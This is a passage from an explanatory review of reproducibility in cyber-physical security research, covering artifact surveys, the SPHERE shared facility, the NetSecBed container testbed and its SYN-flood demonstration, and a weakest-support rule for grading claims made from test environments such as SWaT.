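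Running a published experiment is also easier than reusing its code for a new one. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined 97 programs that had earned the highest badge at ACSAC or PETS, a privacy conference. According to ISI's *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (2026), the study found significant room for improvement. Reuse matters especially for testbeds because visiting researchers usually want to connect a different forecaster or try a new attack.

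Exact reproduction is sometimes impossible. FICS's *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025) gives the example of fields in which the thing under study changes over time, as commercial cars do when their software is updated.

### What surveys of cyber-physical research found

Surveys closer to the subject are older and report worse results. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Zacchia Lun, D'Innocenzo and colleagues, 2016) covers 118 studies that proposed a method of attacking or defending cyber-physical systems. None of them provided a replication package, meaning the materials another team would need to repeat the work. Very few security papers of any kind came with code at the time, so the figure is probably out of date.

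Missing packages matter less for the many studies here that were largely mathematical, because a reader can check a proof or reprogram a short algorithm if the paper states it completely. A study that depends on a particular grid model, a trained network and dozens of settings is much harder to rebuild from its text.

The survey also shows that 82 of the 118 studies had no controller to close the loop, and 100 ignored the communication network, including delays, lost messages and limited capacity. Another team could reproduce all of these results exactly without learning what the attacks would do in closed loop. Zacchia Lun and colleagues found the most realistic tests in research on power grids, but even that field had no common benchmark.

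Surveys of testbeds are a poor guide to which ones an outsider can use. Conti and colleagues note that a 2015 survey of 30 industrial testbeds included some that were designed but never built. A 2019 comparison of 11 datasets included one that has since disappeared. Conti and colleagues set up a website to keep their own list current, which is sensible as long as someone maintains it.

*A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (Ukwandu, Ben Farah and colleagues, 2020) lists more than 40 platforms and marks only three as open source. More of them may be open source, because the table uses the same letter for "no" and for missing information. The review also describes an earlier survey that found a trade-off between a platform's capabilities and its cost, which gives teams a reason to share equipment or replace it with software.

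### SPHERE

SPHERE, which takes the first of these routes, is a project to provide security researchers with shared computing resources that make experiments easier to reproduce. Olszewski and colleagues put the programs they could obtain into containers and, in 2025, were moving all 579 sets of material from their study to SPHERE. If the move succeeds, later researchers could start from a working setup instead of having to find missing packages.

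Shared computers alone would not be enough for many cyber-physical experiments. In the 2025 study, 57 programs could not run because they needed special equipment or a licence. To repeat an attack on a water plant, a team needs the controllers and either the plant or a good simulation of it. The Bristol team shows that partners can use physical equipment remotely through a controlled gateway, but they still have to take turns.

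The waiting time can be long. If each run on a shared plant takes an hour, including resetting the tanks and valves, an experiment with 30 clean and 30 attacked runs takes 60 hours, or seven and a half working days. With 250 working days a year and no breakdowns, the plant could host about 33 such experiments. If a third of the time went to repeating other teams' work, only about 22 new experiments would fit.

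### NetSecBed

A team can instead publish a testbed that others run on their own computers. *NetSecBed* (Bitzki, Kreutz and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 60 attack scenarios and nine kinds of target service, including web servers, databases and messaging systems for connected devices. Every attacker, target and source of normal traffic has its own container. Researchers can add an attack without changing the core of the testbed by building a container for the attack, writing a script that starts it, and registering it in a settings file.

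Each experiment has a warm-up, an attack and a recovery period. Throughout, the testbed checks whether the target responds and how quickly. It saves each run's network traffic, measurements and settings in a separate folder, which contains much of the information that belongs in a provenance record.

Bitzki and colleagues demonstrated the testbed with a SYN flood, an attack that sends a server many connection requests but never completes the connections. At up to 100 packets per second, the attack had no visible effect. Every test request succeeded, with a median response time of about 3 milliseconds. With no limit on the rate, only 55.6% of the requests succeeded, and the median rose to 1,276 milliseconds. The server recovered after the attack.

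The demonstration shows that the testbed can run an attack and measure its effect, but it does not test reproducibility. Bitzki and colleagues developed the software on two ordinary PCs, but they neither compare results between the two machines nor report how much repeated runs varied. The unlimited flood is the attack setting most likely to give different results on other computers, because a faster one may send more packets. The success rate of 55.6% is also hard to check, because the paper lists 49 samples for the attack period and no whole number of successes out of 49 gives that percentage. The figure may be an average over several runs.

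A better test would hold the rate at a level that makes some requests fail, run the attack 30 times on each PC, and compare the two sets of results. Outsiders could do this if they had the software, but Bitzki and colleagues removed its web address from the paper for anonymous review.

NetSecBed has no physical process and no attacks on industrial protocols. In the paper's comparison, four testbeds for grids and industrial control offer only two to ten attacks each, but they cover the protocols those systems use, and some include real hardware. NetSecBed would therefore be more useful for generating traffic to train an intrusion detector than for testing whether an attack could make a tank overflow.

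### Cost, access and upkeep

| | Shared facility | Downloadable package |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for the operator, lower for each visiting team | Low if ordinary computers are enough |
| Realism | Can include real controllers and plants | Limited to what software can imitate |
| Access | Visitors need permission and a time slot | Anyone with the files can start immediately |
| Upkeep | Depends on the operator's staff and funding | Copies survive, but the software they rely on changes |

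Shared facilities and released code packages can both become unusable once their funding ends. A facility closes or stops accepting visitors when nobody pays its staff, and the results from its equipment then become hard to check. Code packages usually deteriorate more gradually. Olszewski and colleagues found 56 broken links to code, more than half of them for work from the previous four years. Some programs required versions of other software that no longer existed, and one stopped working because another developer had changed the software it relied on.

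Containers only partly solve the problem, since several of the programs came with container recipes that no longer worked. Even if a team has kept the finished container image, someone still has to repair security flaws and adapt the testbed to new hardware. Mirkovic and Balenson have proposed "living artifacts", which ISI describes as a way to keep research useful long after publication. Turning a testbed into a living artifact would be a better use of a grant's final months than adding features, especially if other groups already use it.

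Researchers could combine the two approaches by developing an experiment in containers on their own computers and booking the shared plant only for the final runs. This would shorten the queue, because they would find most programming errors before their time slot began.

### What each kind of environment can support

An outsider who reruns an experiment still has to decide what the result implies for a real system. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose a method for this in *AI Sandboxes*. They list 15 kinds of support that a test environment can give a claim, such as realistic timing, a realistic plant, containment, reproducibility and evidence that results transfer to the real system, and grade each as absent, weak, moderate or strong for the particular claim.

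Their rule is that a claim can be no stronger than its weakest necessary support:

L(D) = min e(d), for every d in Rel(D)

Here D is the claim, Rel(D) is the set of supports without which it would fail, e(d) is the grade of each support d, and L(D) is the highest grade the claim can receive.

One of their examples is the claim that a detector tested on the SWaT water treatment plant would protect a different water plant. SWaT can provide strong observation, containment and network realism, but the claim is weak because there is only weak evidence that SWaT's attacks resemble those the other plant would face or that the results would transfer. A narrower claim, that the detector performed a certain way on SWaT against the recorded attacks, does not need evidence of transfer and can be much stronger.

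Singh and colleagues also graded 11 families of test environment against claims about real systems. The table shows four of them. A digital twin is a virtual model that receives data from a real plant.

| Environment | What it can support | Strong points | Weak points for a claim about a real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid co-simulation | Studies of how power, communication and control interact | Network realism, connection to real devices | Transfer to a real grid, openness |
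| Industrial security ranges, including SWaT and WADI | Attack exercises and tests of detectors | Control of the experiment, observation, containment, network realism, real devices, attacks | Transfer to other plants, scale |
| Driving simulation | Closed-loop tests in chosen scenarios | Control of the experiment, reusable scenarios | Timing, network realism, transfer to the road |
| Digital twins | Monitoring, replay and "what if" studies | Observation, records of oversight | Reusable scenarios, attacks, transfer to real operation |

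No testbed family received a strong grade for realistic sensing, a realistic plant or transfer. Grid co-simulation received a grade between strong and weak for timing, but an individual setup can be much worse if its exchange step is too long. Singh and colleagues say that a family's grades cannot replace an assessment of the particular experiment.

The rule is useful because it stops a team from making up for a missing plant with a very large number of runs. It is deliberately crude. A claim with one weak support receives the same grade as a claim with ten, so readers need the full list of grades, which Singh and colleagues recommend keeping. Singh and colleagues based the grades on their own judgement of published sources and report no new experiments to test them.

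Which items a team counts as necessary can matter more than the grades. A team could leave transfer off the list and call its claim strong without collecting new data. Singh and colleagues require teams to derive the list from the hazards and the threat model, and forbid dropping an item because its grade is inconvenient. Two careful teams could still disagree, but they would be able to identify where they disagree.

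Under this rule, adding another 60 attacks to NetSecBed would not strengthen a claim about a water plant, because the testbed doesn't include one. A team that had tested its detector only on SWaT would benefit from access to a second water plant with different equipment, because it could then measure how well the detector transfers.
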